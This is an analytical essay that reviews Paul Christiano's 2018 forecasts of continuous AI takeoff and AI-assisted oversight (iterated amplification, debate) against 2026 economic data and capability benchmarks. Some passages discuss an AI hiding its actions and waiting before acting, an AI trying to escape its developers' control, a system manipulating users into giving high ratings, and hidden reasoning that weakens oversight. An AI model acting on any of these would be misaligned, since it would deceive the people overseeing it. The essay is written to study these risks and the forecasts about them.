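# How the 2018 predictions of continuous AI takeoff and AI-assisted oversight have fared since 2019

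## What did the 2018 forecasts of gradual takeoff and AI-assisted oversight say?

Paul Christiano researches AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that try to do what people want. In 2018, while working at the AI company OpenAI, he published forecasts about how abruptly AI would change the world and whether people could supervise more capable systems. He predicted that AI would transform the world through a steep but continuous acceleration, without a sudden leap from modest systems to overwhelming ones. He and several colleagues also thought people could probably keep judging AI systems whose work was too hard for them to evaluate alone, if other AI systems helped, and they proposed ways to organise that help.

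"Takeoff" is the transition to very powerful AI. Its speed was already in dispute in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson argued that it would be gradual and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that it would be abrupt. Hanson thought the first advanced AIs would be uploaded human brains, which looks less likely now that machine learning has progressed further than brain uploading. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2022), Christiano took over the gradualist side, reviving some of Hanson's arguments and adding new ones.

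### The order of doublings

*Takeoff speeds*, an essay that Christiano (2018) posted on his blog on 24 February, stated the gradualist view as a prediction that anyone can check against economic statistics. He predicted that world output, the total real value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before any two-year doubling.

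At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in eight years requires growth of about 9% a year, in four years about 19%, in two years about 41% and in one year 100%. So even the "slow" forecast has the world economy growing at several times its normal rate for four years, and then faster. In the fast takeoff that Christiano argued against, growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of growth at 30%.

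On the sensible reading, "complete" means that the four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. If the intervals could overlap, the forecast could never fail, because in any growing economy, output also doubles over the four years that end with a one-year doubling.

Christiano used economic output as a proxy for AI's other large effects, such as military advantage. Yudkowsky and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo have objected that AI could become decisive before its effects show up in output. In a later online exchange, Christiano gave about a 30% chance that his prediction would fail and output would double in one year without first doubling over four years.

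His main argument for the forecast is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one, because it is easier to make. That slightly worse AI, he argues, would itself transform the world, producing growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the better one would. In his example, AI that is "merely very powerful" might bring 50% annual growth years before 100% growth is possible.

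Yudkowsky accepts something like the first step but rejects the second. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published exchange that opens with his commentary on the essay, he argues that the existence of a precursor with 95% of the technology does not imply the existence of one with even 10% of the impact. He points out that the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their Flyer were not working aeroplanes that simply flew 80% slower.

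Yudkowsky's best example is the human species. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but far less than 10% of the human effect on the planet. Christiano had anticipated this example in his essay. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for anything like economic usefulness, and that a quantity nobody is optimising can jump while the optimised quantity changes smoothly. Developers will optimise AI for usefulness directly, so he expected its usefulness to climb steadily. Yudkowsky answered that the human case still shows that a small change to a brain can open up a great many skills at once, and that nothing rules out a similar change in AI design.

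Christiano's reply weakens the chimpanzee example as evidence against him, but it does much less to show that AI will behave like an ordinary technology. For that, he relies on the usual pattern of human technological development, in which a leap like the one from chimpanzees to humans would be an exception. Both men were reasoning from analogies, which is a good part of why a forecast that could be checked against output figures was useful.

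### Why "slow" meant larger effects sooner

The name "slow takeoff" has caused a lot of confusion, because Christiano was not predicting that powerful AI would take a long time to arrive. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a short companion post, he wrote that the disagreement was about what happens before anyone builds powerful AI. He expected people to make the crucial decisions in a world that weaker AI had already transformed. His opponents expected a world much like that of 2018, except that one group was about to gain a decisive advantage. Relative to the arrival of the most powerful systems, the slow view therefore predicts large effects earlier than the fast view does.

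Yudkowsky thought this description disingenuous, since people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect the large effects to come later. The two descriptions are compatible, because one counts forward from the present and the other counts back from the end of the takeoff. Raemon (2024), in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, adds that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time, because AI contributes to AI research throughout, rather than only near the end as in a sharp takeoff. The term "continuous takeoff" avoids the misunderstanding.

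The takeoff Christiano expected is hard to call slow. In an interview with Filan (2021), host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he guessed that AI would go from doubling human productivity to making human labour obsolete in one to five years. He thought Yudkowsky might expect it to take one month. Christiano was much less sure when AI would double human productivity, and gave it a 5–10% chance of happening within ten years, about 25% within twenty and about 50% within forty.

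Christiano expected the gap to be short because computation was getting cheaper. As hardware and software improve, the cost of getting the same work out of an AI system halves in about a year. This matters little while AI does little of the world's work. Running twice as many neural networks in self-driving cars, for example, would not add much to output. Once AI systems do the work of researchers and labourers, running twice as many is more like doubling the workforce. He allowed for bottlenecks but did not think there were enough to stop several further doublings in quick succession.

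### The problem of judging what one cannot follow

The second forecast starts from a difficulty in training AI, which requires some signal of how well the system is doing. A program can supply that signal for Go, where the rules settle who won, and a person can supply it for driving, where an onlooker can tell good driving from bad. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) focused on tasks they called "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system, setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can understand enough of such a task to judge an answer.

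Christiano and his co-authors warned against training a system on a proxy that is easier to measure than the real aim, because optimising hard for a proxy tends to break the link between the two. In their example, a system that maximises reported user satisfaction may learn to keep up false appearances or to manipulate people into giving high ratings.

In a 2018 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Christiano described an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and backs it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. The person in charge can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it and so permanently give up a large range of things that AI could do. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that would offer a third choice by letting people supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge well unaided. The overseer is whoever or whatever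 does the judging, which can be a person, an AI system or the two together.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the simplest method in this family, and the others build on it. People compare a model's outputs and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and training then adjusts the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This lets people train a model without writing its goal as a formula. Christiano co-wrote a paper on the method in 2017, and in 2018 Christiano and colleagues still counted it among approaches that researchers were only beginning to explore. RLHF alone does not work for tasks beyond human scale, because the reward model can learn only from judgements that people can make.

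### Iterated amplification

Christiano's main proposal for getting past that limit was iterated amplification. A person trains a model, as in ordinary machine learning, but does so with several copies of the current model as assistants. Christiano and colleagues write H for the human expert, X for the model and Amplify^H(X) for the team that the two make up. In the version they spelled out, the model answers questions, and four processes run side by side:

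1. The person takes a hard question and, instead of answering it, poses an easier subquestion. A copy of X answers. The person reads the answer, poses another subquestion, and after a fixed number of these combines what has come back into an answer to the original question.
2. A separate model learns to imitate the person's part in this, that is, which subquestions to ask and how to put the answers together. It spares the person from having to work through every training example.
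3. The imitator and the copies of X answer a large number of further questions in the same way.
4. X trains on those questions and answers until it can produce similar answers directly, in one go, with no splitting.

In the last step, called distillation, a single fast model learns to reproduce the answers of a slower system. This improved model then becomes the new assistant, and the cycle repeats.

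At first X answers at random, so the team is only as good as the person alone. X then learns the simple answers that the person can give unaided. With X supplying those, the person can answer questions one level harder, which X learns in turn. This process repeats, with the team always modestly ahead of X. If all goes well, the final model approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of the person would have said. For example, if every question splits into five, ten levels of splitting produce almost ten million questions at the bottom, and the trained model doesn't have to work through any of them explicitly.

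The paper's worked example is a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. A model that imitated human opinion would inherit human mistakes, and a model that learned from results would have to wait ten years for each new piece of data. The overseer can instead ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each, then split each question further. Usefulness, for instance, depends on likely ridership, delays and which groups of residents each design serves badly. Combining the answers takes value judgements, such as which risks are acceptable, and the hope was that X, the model being trained, would learn these values along with the skill. The paper argues that the overseer has to take part because the goal is defined only by how they split questions and combine answers, not by an outside score.

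Christiano and his co-authors stated explicitly that the method assumes a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than a single copy. In support, they pointed out that human organisations often outperform individuals, and that copies of a model avoid office politics and conflicting incentives. Copies can also work one after another when a task can't be divided into parallel parts. The teamwork doesn't have to be efficient, because the model can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one. But distillation usually loses a little quality, so the model keeps improving only while splitting up tasks adds more than distillation loses. Their experiments used small algorithmic puzzles with a hand-written program in place of the person, so they left open whether people can split up real questions in this way.

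### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate the same year. Two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question that a human judge could not settle alone, and each is trained to win. Each debater has a reason to attack the weakest step in the other's case, which narrows the dispute to a small point that the judge can check without understanding the whole subject. The hope is that a false answer always contains a flaw the honest debater can expose, so that honesty becomes the winning strategy. This fails if a dishonest debater can build an argument so long and tangled that neither side can find the error. Christiano and colleagues considered debate and amplification related because in both methods AI systems help a person by handling subquestions. In amplification an independent copy answers each subquestion, while in debate the answer comes from a system with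 a side to defend.

### How the two forecasts fit together

The two forecasts can be read as a single plan. If AI improves continuously, each new model will have a slightly weaker predecessor that people have used for a while and understand fairly well, and they can use it to help check the new one. Some later writers have described this as an induction in which each trustworthy model helps to make its successor trustworthy.

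Christiano's statements from 2018 are looser than that. In *Takeoff speeds* he wrote that a slow takeoff would give people some time to try different approaches to safety and policymakers time to respond. He added that all this would take only a few years, in a fast-changing world, and that people could easily fail if they had not prepared. The amplification paper does not discuss takeoff. The gradual improvement it describes happens during training (Christiano later explained that the cycle should take exactly as long as ordinary training), so in principle the method could work even if the economy grew in sudden jumps, or fail even if all growth was smooth.

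He came closer to the combined view in 2021, when he told Filan that the transition would go well only if AI systems looked out for human interests along the way. He still distinguished an early period when AI would not yet be competent enough to help much and people would have to do a lot of the work.

Cottier and Shah (2019) spelled out the dependence on continuity in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, which maps how positions in the field depend on one another. They noted that a jump in capability leaves less opportunity to correct course. They discussed the hope that an AI disposed to help its overseer would tend to correct small errors in its own alignment, and observed that anyone who plans to develop such an AI by trial and error is assuming ample room for mistakes, and hence no jump. They also described how a gradual transition could go wrong, since small problems might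 accumulate if the economic incentive to continue outweighs the current problem at each step.

So continuity supplies an assistant only slightly weaker than the system under review, but that assistant may not be good enough. Yudkowsky gave a good reason for doubt in his commentary, arguing that an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have an incentive to behave well and wait, while one that could hide everything would have an incentive to act. The behaviour that overseers see could therefore change all at once even if capability rose smoothly between those two points. Small shortfalls in oversight also compound. If, for illustration, AI systems improved by 20% per generation on some common scale and their assisted overseers by 15%, then even without a sudden jump the systems would gain about 50% on the overseers over ten generations.

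The 2018 forecasts therefore come apart into six claims, any of which could hold while others fail:

1. World output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in one year, and over eight years before it doubles in two.
2. AI capability advances without large jumps, so that every leading system has a recent predecessor nearly as good. This could be true even if the economy were slow to show it.
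3. Training AI on costly human judgement is practical, which means that a model can learn what people want from an amount of feedback that developers can afford to collect.
4. People can split hard judgements into easier ones, and the recombined answers are better than what a single copy of the model would have given.
5. Honesty has the advantage in debate: when both sides argue as well as they can, the true answer tends to win over a judge who knows less than either of them.
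6. AI assistance improves as fast as the systems that people use it to oversee.

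## Has the world economy followed the predicted sequence of doublings?

Christiano's forecast about output is still unresolved, because the world economy has never doubled within four years, let alone one. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and expects 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, as Khaleej Times reported in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). Growth would have to roughly triple for output to double in eight years, the slowest doubling in Christiano's sequence.

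The IMF sees two opposing forces behind the steady growth of the world economy, according to KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%*. AI investment is lifting growth in some countries, while the war in the Middle East is raising energy costs for others. AI is therefore adding more to growth than the world total suggests, but far too little to start the predicted sequence of doublings.

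### How much warning a takeoff would give

Ordinary growth in 2026 would count against the forecast only if growth could be expected to speed up well before a four-year doubling. Christiano later worked through a simple model in an online discussion, and in that model there is very little warning of such a doubling.

Suppose people produce a fixed 100 units a year and AI produces a further A units this year, with AI output growing by a factor of r every year. Total output at least doubles over the next year if 100 + rA is at least 2(100 + A), which first happens when A reaches 100/(r − 2). That threshold is 100, the same as human output, if AI output triples every year, and 50 if it quadruples. The table starts four years before AI output reaches the threshold, so the first one-year doubling runs from year 4 to year 5.

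| Year | Total output if AI output triples yearly | Growth over the year | Total output if AI output quadruples yearly | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101.2 | – | 100.2 | – |
| 1 | 103.7 | 2.4% | 100.8 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 111.1 | 7.1% | 103.1 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 133.3 | 20% | 112.5 | 9.1% |
| 4 | 200 | 50% | 150 | 33% |
| 5 | 400 | 100% | 300 | 100% |

If AI output triples each year, total output grows by 98% in the four years before the one-year doubling begins, just short of a doubling. Ordinary growth in human output of 3% a year raises that to 119%. If AI output quadruples each year, total output grows by only 50% over those four years, and the forecast fails. If AI output only doubles each year, total output never doubles within a single year.

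So whether Christiano turns out to be right depends on how fast AI output grows in the final few years, which is hard to predict from the economy four years earlier. In year 1 of either path, AI adds so little that an economist could attribute the extra growth to an ordinary good year.

Christiano thought that AI output was already more than tripling each year, from a tiny base. Taken literally, his model then implies that his own forecast will fail. But he expected several things to slow the last steps, above all that people and AI systems produce more together than the sum of what they would produce separately. AI would then raise output earlier, and replacing the last human workers would add less. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that one such effect, people remaining better at long tasks, would be enough to make takeoff clearly slow. Others in the discussion thought the gains from people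 and AI working together would be too small to matter.

He nevertheless raised his probability that the forecast would fail from 30% to 40–50%. He assigned almost all of that probability to near misses, and less than 10% to a sudden leap of the kind his opponents expected. The forecast could therefore fail even if growth was much closer to Christiano's picture than to a jump from 3% to 3,000%. On the quadrupling path, for example, the economy grows by 9% and then 33% in the two years before it doubles. He also expected the answer to depend on accounting, since some ways of valuing AI research relative to other intellectual work would show a fast takeoff and others a slow one.

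### Forecasters and historical precedents

Users of Metaculus, a website that pools their probability estimates, are about as unsure as Christiano is. On *Will there be a complete 4 year interval* (2018), which uses his wording, 221 forecasters gave his prediction a 57% chance in April 2025, with a range of 40–65%. The estimate was also 57% in December 2024 and October 2025. On the companion question, *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), 45 forecasters gave a 61% chance in September 2025.

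These estimates are hard to reconcile with another. WilliamKiely (2020), a user of the site, asked in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* whether output would double over any four-year interval before 2050. The crowd's estimate rose from 34% in December 2024 to 43% in October 2025. A four-year doubling can't come first unless it happens, and both questions are due to be settled around the start of 2050, so the 57% should be no higher than the 43%. Perhaps forecasters answered the original question as if a one-year doubling were certain to happen eventually, or perhaps the 222 people on one question think differently from the 92 on the other. It would be a mistake to rely on the exact number in either case.

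History offers a different kind of evidence. AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI might develop, checked whether world output had ever doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times as many. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) found two apparent cases:

- Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
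- It doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. At the rate of growth just before this period, a doubling would have taken around 45,000 years.

The Industrial Revolution is not on the list because the world economy, though it sped up enormously, passed through the intermediate speeds on the way. The 300 years after 1300 are nearly a third case, since output doubled in that time and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. But output had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200, and AI Impacts attributed the difference to a decline in output between 1100 and 1300.

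This mildly supports Christiano's prediction, since growth has followed his pattern for the last five thousand years. The older exceptions are harder to dismiss than their age suggests, because one of them coincides with the start of agriculture. Agriculture changed how people produced nearly everything, which arguably makes it the best precedent for what advanced AI would do. But estimates of output in 10,000 BC are very unreliable.

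### Whether output is the right thing to watch

In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky predicted that world output would stay on trend "up until the world ends abruptly". He thinks regulation holds back most of the economy more than a shortage of clever ideas does. For example, designing a vaccine can take a day, but getting permission to sell it takes years. AI that sped up design would therefore add little to output until some AI became capable enough to bypass regulators altogether.

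Christiano replied that factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment leave plenty of room for growth, and that countries probably wouldn't all refuse to build them. He also complained that someone who expects nothing unusual until the end can't claim credit for what happens before it. As an earlier test, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed whether world output would grow by 10% in a single year "before doom". Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, but he agreed that 10% growth clearly caused by widespread AI would sound much more like Christiano's story than his own. Christiano noted that betting on this was difficult because Yudkowsky could not win until the world ended.

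Growth of 3% therefore barely helps settle their argument, because both expected it at this stage. A year of 10% growth driven by AI would be strong evidence for Christiano. More years of ordinary growth would be weak evidence either way until AI is much more capable than it is now.

Kokotajlo objects that people should care about the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. That point and faster growth both result from AI capabilities, but possibly from different capabilities and after different delays. An AI system that can neutralise its opponents may do so much faster than a new product can spread through the world economy.

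His historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, and others could do little to reverse it. World economic growth did not really pick up until around 1850, so anyone relying on output figures would have recognized the shift about 150 years too late.

Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first. He argued that AI products would have far shorter development cycles than past products, so companies could use a system in the months or years before a much better one existed. That is plausible for software, but less so for anything that needs new buildings or new laws. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt have pointed out that technologies such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo required costly reorganisation, which can reduce output at first. Kokotajlo's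 argument shows that low growth is a poor reason to feel safe, although it doesn't show that the point of no return will come first, and he doesn't claim that it does.

A third criticism is directed at people who expect very powerful AI soon. Critics who accept Christiano's test say that if such AI arrives in an economy like the present one, takeoff will have been fast by his definition, however smoothly the technology improved.

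If the IMF's forecasts hold, world output will grow by only about 10% over the three years from 2025 to 2027. Output would then have to grow by about 81% in 2028 for 2025–2028 to count as a four-year doubling, or by about 37% in each of 2028 and 2029 for 2026–2029 to count. So if the first one-year doubling begins before 2030, Christiano's forecast will almost certainly have failed.

The prediction could still hold if very powerful AI arrives before 2030, provided output responds slowly. Robots and power stations take time to build, so four years of 19% growth might come between the invention and the first one-year doubling. The statistics would show a slow takeoff even if the technology had arrived abruptly. I think this is the test's most serious weakness, because the test can be wrong in both directions.

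### Does the world already look transformed?

*Takeoff speeds* also predicts, more loosely, that incredibly powerful AI would emerge in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening" and people were probably already alarmed. In 2021, Christiano told Yudkowsky what he would count as crazy: Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, chip manufacturing expanding so fast that it bid up the price of its inputs, and AI revenues probably in the trillions. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" by his own view.

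Investment has moved furthest in that direction. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, up 77% in a year (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). The IMF's chief economist, Silvana Tenreyro, said that world trade grew by 8.3% between 2023 and 2025 and would have grown by only 4.6% without AI products (Cyprus Mail, *AI boom bolstered growth in global trade, benefiting China and India*, 2026). The IMF also noted that the rapidly increasing cost of memory chips had begun to affect consumer prices in some advanced economies, according to a Chinese report on its October forecasts (Hou, *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*, 2026).

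AI revenue is still far below trillions of dollars a year. Reuters (2026) reported that the AI company Anthropic's annual revenue run rate was above $65 billion at the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion in late September (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Both figures come from unnamed sources. Together they are about a thousandth of annual world output, which is well over $100 trillion.

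Christiano's rule of thumb was that a slow takeoff was very likely if AI revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars before AI transformed the world. If revenue reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the result would depend heavily on how the accounts valued speculative investment in AI. Revenue is currently in the lower range and growing quickly. Estimates of its growth in 2025 run from about threefold to nearly sevenfold, depending mostly on the starting figure.

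If we treat that revenue as AI output in the simple model, AI produces 0.1 units and people produce 100. If AI output triples each year, the first one-year doubling would begin in a little over six years, roughly in line with the forecast. If it quadruples each year, that doubling would begin in about four and a half years, and the forecast would fail. Revenue is a rough measure of output, and sales that start from so small a base rarely keep multiplying at the same rate. Still, current growth is close enough to the dividing line between these two outcomes that it favours neither side.

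Companies are using AI more widely than they are profiting from it. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. Stefano Scarpetta, chief economist of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, says in Financial Express' *How AI could boost global growth* that businesses make limited use of AI in their core functions and lag behind consumers.

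The evidence of transformation is weakest in productivity, which matters most for Christiano's argument. He expected growth to accelerate because AI would do the work of researchers and labourers. At present, AI contributes to growth mostly because people are building data centres and the chips that go into them. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, called it a "demand shock, an investment shock" and credited it with keeping world growth around 3%, as Khaleej Times reported in *IMF says AI investment keeps global growth around 3%* (2026). Building data centres would add to output even if nobody found a use for them afterwards. Hou quotes the IMF as saying that it remains to be seen whether this demand will lead to higher productivity.

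Era Dabla-Norris, a deputy director at the IMF, said that the evidence for productivity gains across whole economies was so far "much less" than the investment might suggest. The IMF estimates that effective adoption could add up to half a percentage point to annual world growth in the medium term. The full half point would shorten the doubling time from about 23 years to about 20. The OECD's estimate for its members is an extra 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points of productivity growth a year, and even the top of that range is far too small to produce an eight-year doubling. But neither estimate is much evidence against Christiano, because neither describes a world in which AI can do most human work.

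Alarm about AI is more widespread than the economic transformation it was predicted to cause. Georgieva called AI a "slow-moving tsunami", and Kevin Warsh, who chairs the US Federal Reserve, called it the "most consequential change" to the world economy in his lifetime, according to Daily Sabah's *World leaders weigh on AI's role as driver of growth, its risks*. Some of the strongest calls for restraint come from inside the industry. Dario Amodei, who worked with Christiano on amplification and debate and now runs Anthropic, argued for slowing development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, publicly agreed.

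In 2021, Yudkowsky doubted that alarm of this kind would change much. He compared it to Covid, which frightened everyone but didn't put drastic measures on the agenda, such as rushing to build more vaccine factories. The response to AI in 2026 looks similar so far. Amodei and Altman want a slower pace, President Trump wants limited regulation, and the companies are still spending more each year. Christiano was right that people would start to worry before AI transformed the economy, but he also predicted that the economy would change visibly by the time incredibly powerful AI arrived, and most of that change has yet to happen.

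## Has AI capability advanced without large jumps?

Christiano's forecast about economic output depends on the claim that every leading AI system has a recent predecessor nearly as good. That claim is easier to test than the forecast itself, because researchers have scored most major models since 2023 on common scales. The scores have mostly risen smoothly, with one modest jump in late 2024 and faster growth since then.

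### Measuring a jump

In its research on past technologies, AI Impacts measured jumps, or discontinuities, by comparing each new result with what the earlier trend predicted for that date. It expressed the gap in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a score has been rising by 5 points a year and a new system lands 10 points above the trend, the discontinuity is two years. If the score instead starts rising by 15 points a year, with each system a little better than the last, progress has accelerated without a discontinuity. Christiano predicted acceleration, so faster progress alone is not evidence against his prediction.

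AI Impacts searched 38 historical trends that seemed likely to contain jumps and found ten events that each equaled more than a century of earlier progress. Some of these events mattered little in practice. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells about six times higher than anything people had launched before, but it had little military success. This fits Christiano's view that jumps are more common in quantities that nobody is trying hard to improve.

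### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many standard tests (benchmarks) into a single score for each model. According to Globaia, a site that charts the scores, the scale is linear but arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful. Scores can also shift by a few points when Epoch adds new models and tests.

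In the data up to 1 September 2026, the best score rose by about 6 points a year among older models and by 14 points a year among reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem at length in writing before they answer, and developers train them heavily on problems whose answers a program can check.

The clearest jump came with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, which scored 142.7 (90% interval 140.9 to 143.7). The older trend predicted about 134.3 for the next model, with a 90% range whose upper limit was about 139. The 8.4-point gap equals about 1.3 years of progress at the older rate. Even this jump came in two steps, because the smaller o1-mini had scored 136.6 three months earlier.

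Eleven more models had set records by June 2026. None beat the previous record by more than 3.2 points, which is less than three months of progress at the new rate, and all of them scored within about two points of the new trend line. Epoch later gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, a score of 167. This beat the previous record by more, about 4.5 points, but was less than two points above the trend line. These results are the best evidence for the claim that each leading system has a recent predecessor nearly as good.

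A jump of 1.3 years is tiny compared with the ones AI Impacts found. But Christiano expected the transition to take one to five years, so a jump of that size in the middle of takeoff could use up much of the time people were counting on.

It is also unclear whether the faster pace is steady or still increasing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later results. A pair of straight lines described three of the measures best, with a one-off jump between the lines and a slope two to three times steeper for reasoning models. But several curves that keep bending upwards also did well, so the researchers could not determine a growth rate. These curves look similar over two years but have very different implications for takeoff.

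The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It uses WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems on which models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers have not focused their training on such conditions, but notes that there is only about a year of earlier data to compare with.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures capability in units that are easier to interpret. It estimates how long skilled people need for each task in a set, mostly in software, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take skilled people two hours, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster.

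The table compares the index with the horizons that METR (2026) published in January. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered some recent values.

| Model | Released | Epoch index (90% interval) | 50% time horizon in minutes (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 (139.7–143.1) | 60 (32–106) |
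| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 (148.0–152.7) | 320 (170–729) |

METR's time horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024, so it shows the same acceleration as Epoch's data. But the confidence intervals are wide enough to hide a jump of a whole doubling, so the smooth curve is weaker evidence of continuity than it appears.

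The trend also depends on which tasks METR includes. When it enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 as a result. Uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans matters less for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

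Some of the apparent acceleration may come from measuring AI capability by how long tasks take people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models made the easier increase between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would have made progress look faster than it was. This can't explain all of the acceleration, because Epoch's index sped up at about the same time and doesn't use human working time as its scale.

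The larger problem is that the tasks have become too easy for the models. Only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described the set as nearly saturated. In May, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model can do nearly every task in a test, nobody can tell from the result whether it is slightly or vastly better than its predecessor.

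METR's researchers responded with longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff found none of them useful. The smooth curves therefore mainly describe programming, mathematics and other work that a program can mark. Nobody has a comparable record for judgement, so a jump there would be harder to notice.

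### Why single tests leap

Progress often looks much more abrupt on individual benchmarks than in the averages. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions, is an extreme case. According to its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, the best AI score was about 0.5% at release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra reached 63% in September. Scores can also rise quickly on more ordinary benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

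Scores on a new benchmark can jump partly because designers usually choose problems that current models fail. The test therefore starts near zero and has no earlier trend against which to measure a discontinuity. If its problems are also similar in difficulty, a model that can solve one can soon solve most of them.

All-or-nothing scoring makes progress look more sudden than it is. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step wrong 10% of the time completes the task in only 0.5% of attempts. If developers keep halving the error rate, success rises to about 8%, then 28%, 53% and 73%. The error rate falls by the same proportion each time, but someone who looks only at completed tasks sees almost no progress at first and then rapid improvement.

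Scores also depend on the harness, the software that presents problems to a model and manages its memory and tools. The ARC Prize Foundation ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on the same day. The model scored 63% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory features designed by OpenAI. Comparing an old model in a plain harness with a new model in a better one would mix progress in models with progress in harnesses.

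Technologies can cross thresholds in the world as well as on tests. Aeroplanes had been improving for years before one could cross the Atlantic without stopping, but the first to do so was already much faster than any ship, so the record crossing time fell abruptly. Similarly, if some dangerous ability is of little use at 90% but very useful at 100%, AI's effect on the world could change suddenly while an index of its capabilities rises smoothly. Averages are least useful against Yudkowsky's argument in such cases.

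Christiano's side can reasonably answer that partial success is usually useful. People can finish a job that AI has nearly done. If an AI succeeds only one time in a hundred, they can run it a few hundred times, provided they can recognise success and failures have little consequence. Those conditions hold for much of programming, but not for an AI trying to escape its developers' control, because its first attempt may alert them.

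Reasoning that people cannot read may be an exception to the smooth record. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested models on problems they had to solve without writing out their working. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 tests, while GPT-5.5, released less than five months earlier, did so on four. The paper calls its estimate rough because the tests had become too easy to show how far Astra had advanced. If the gain is real, oversight that relies on reading a model's working could become less effective faster than the general index suggests.

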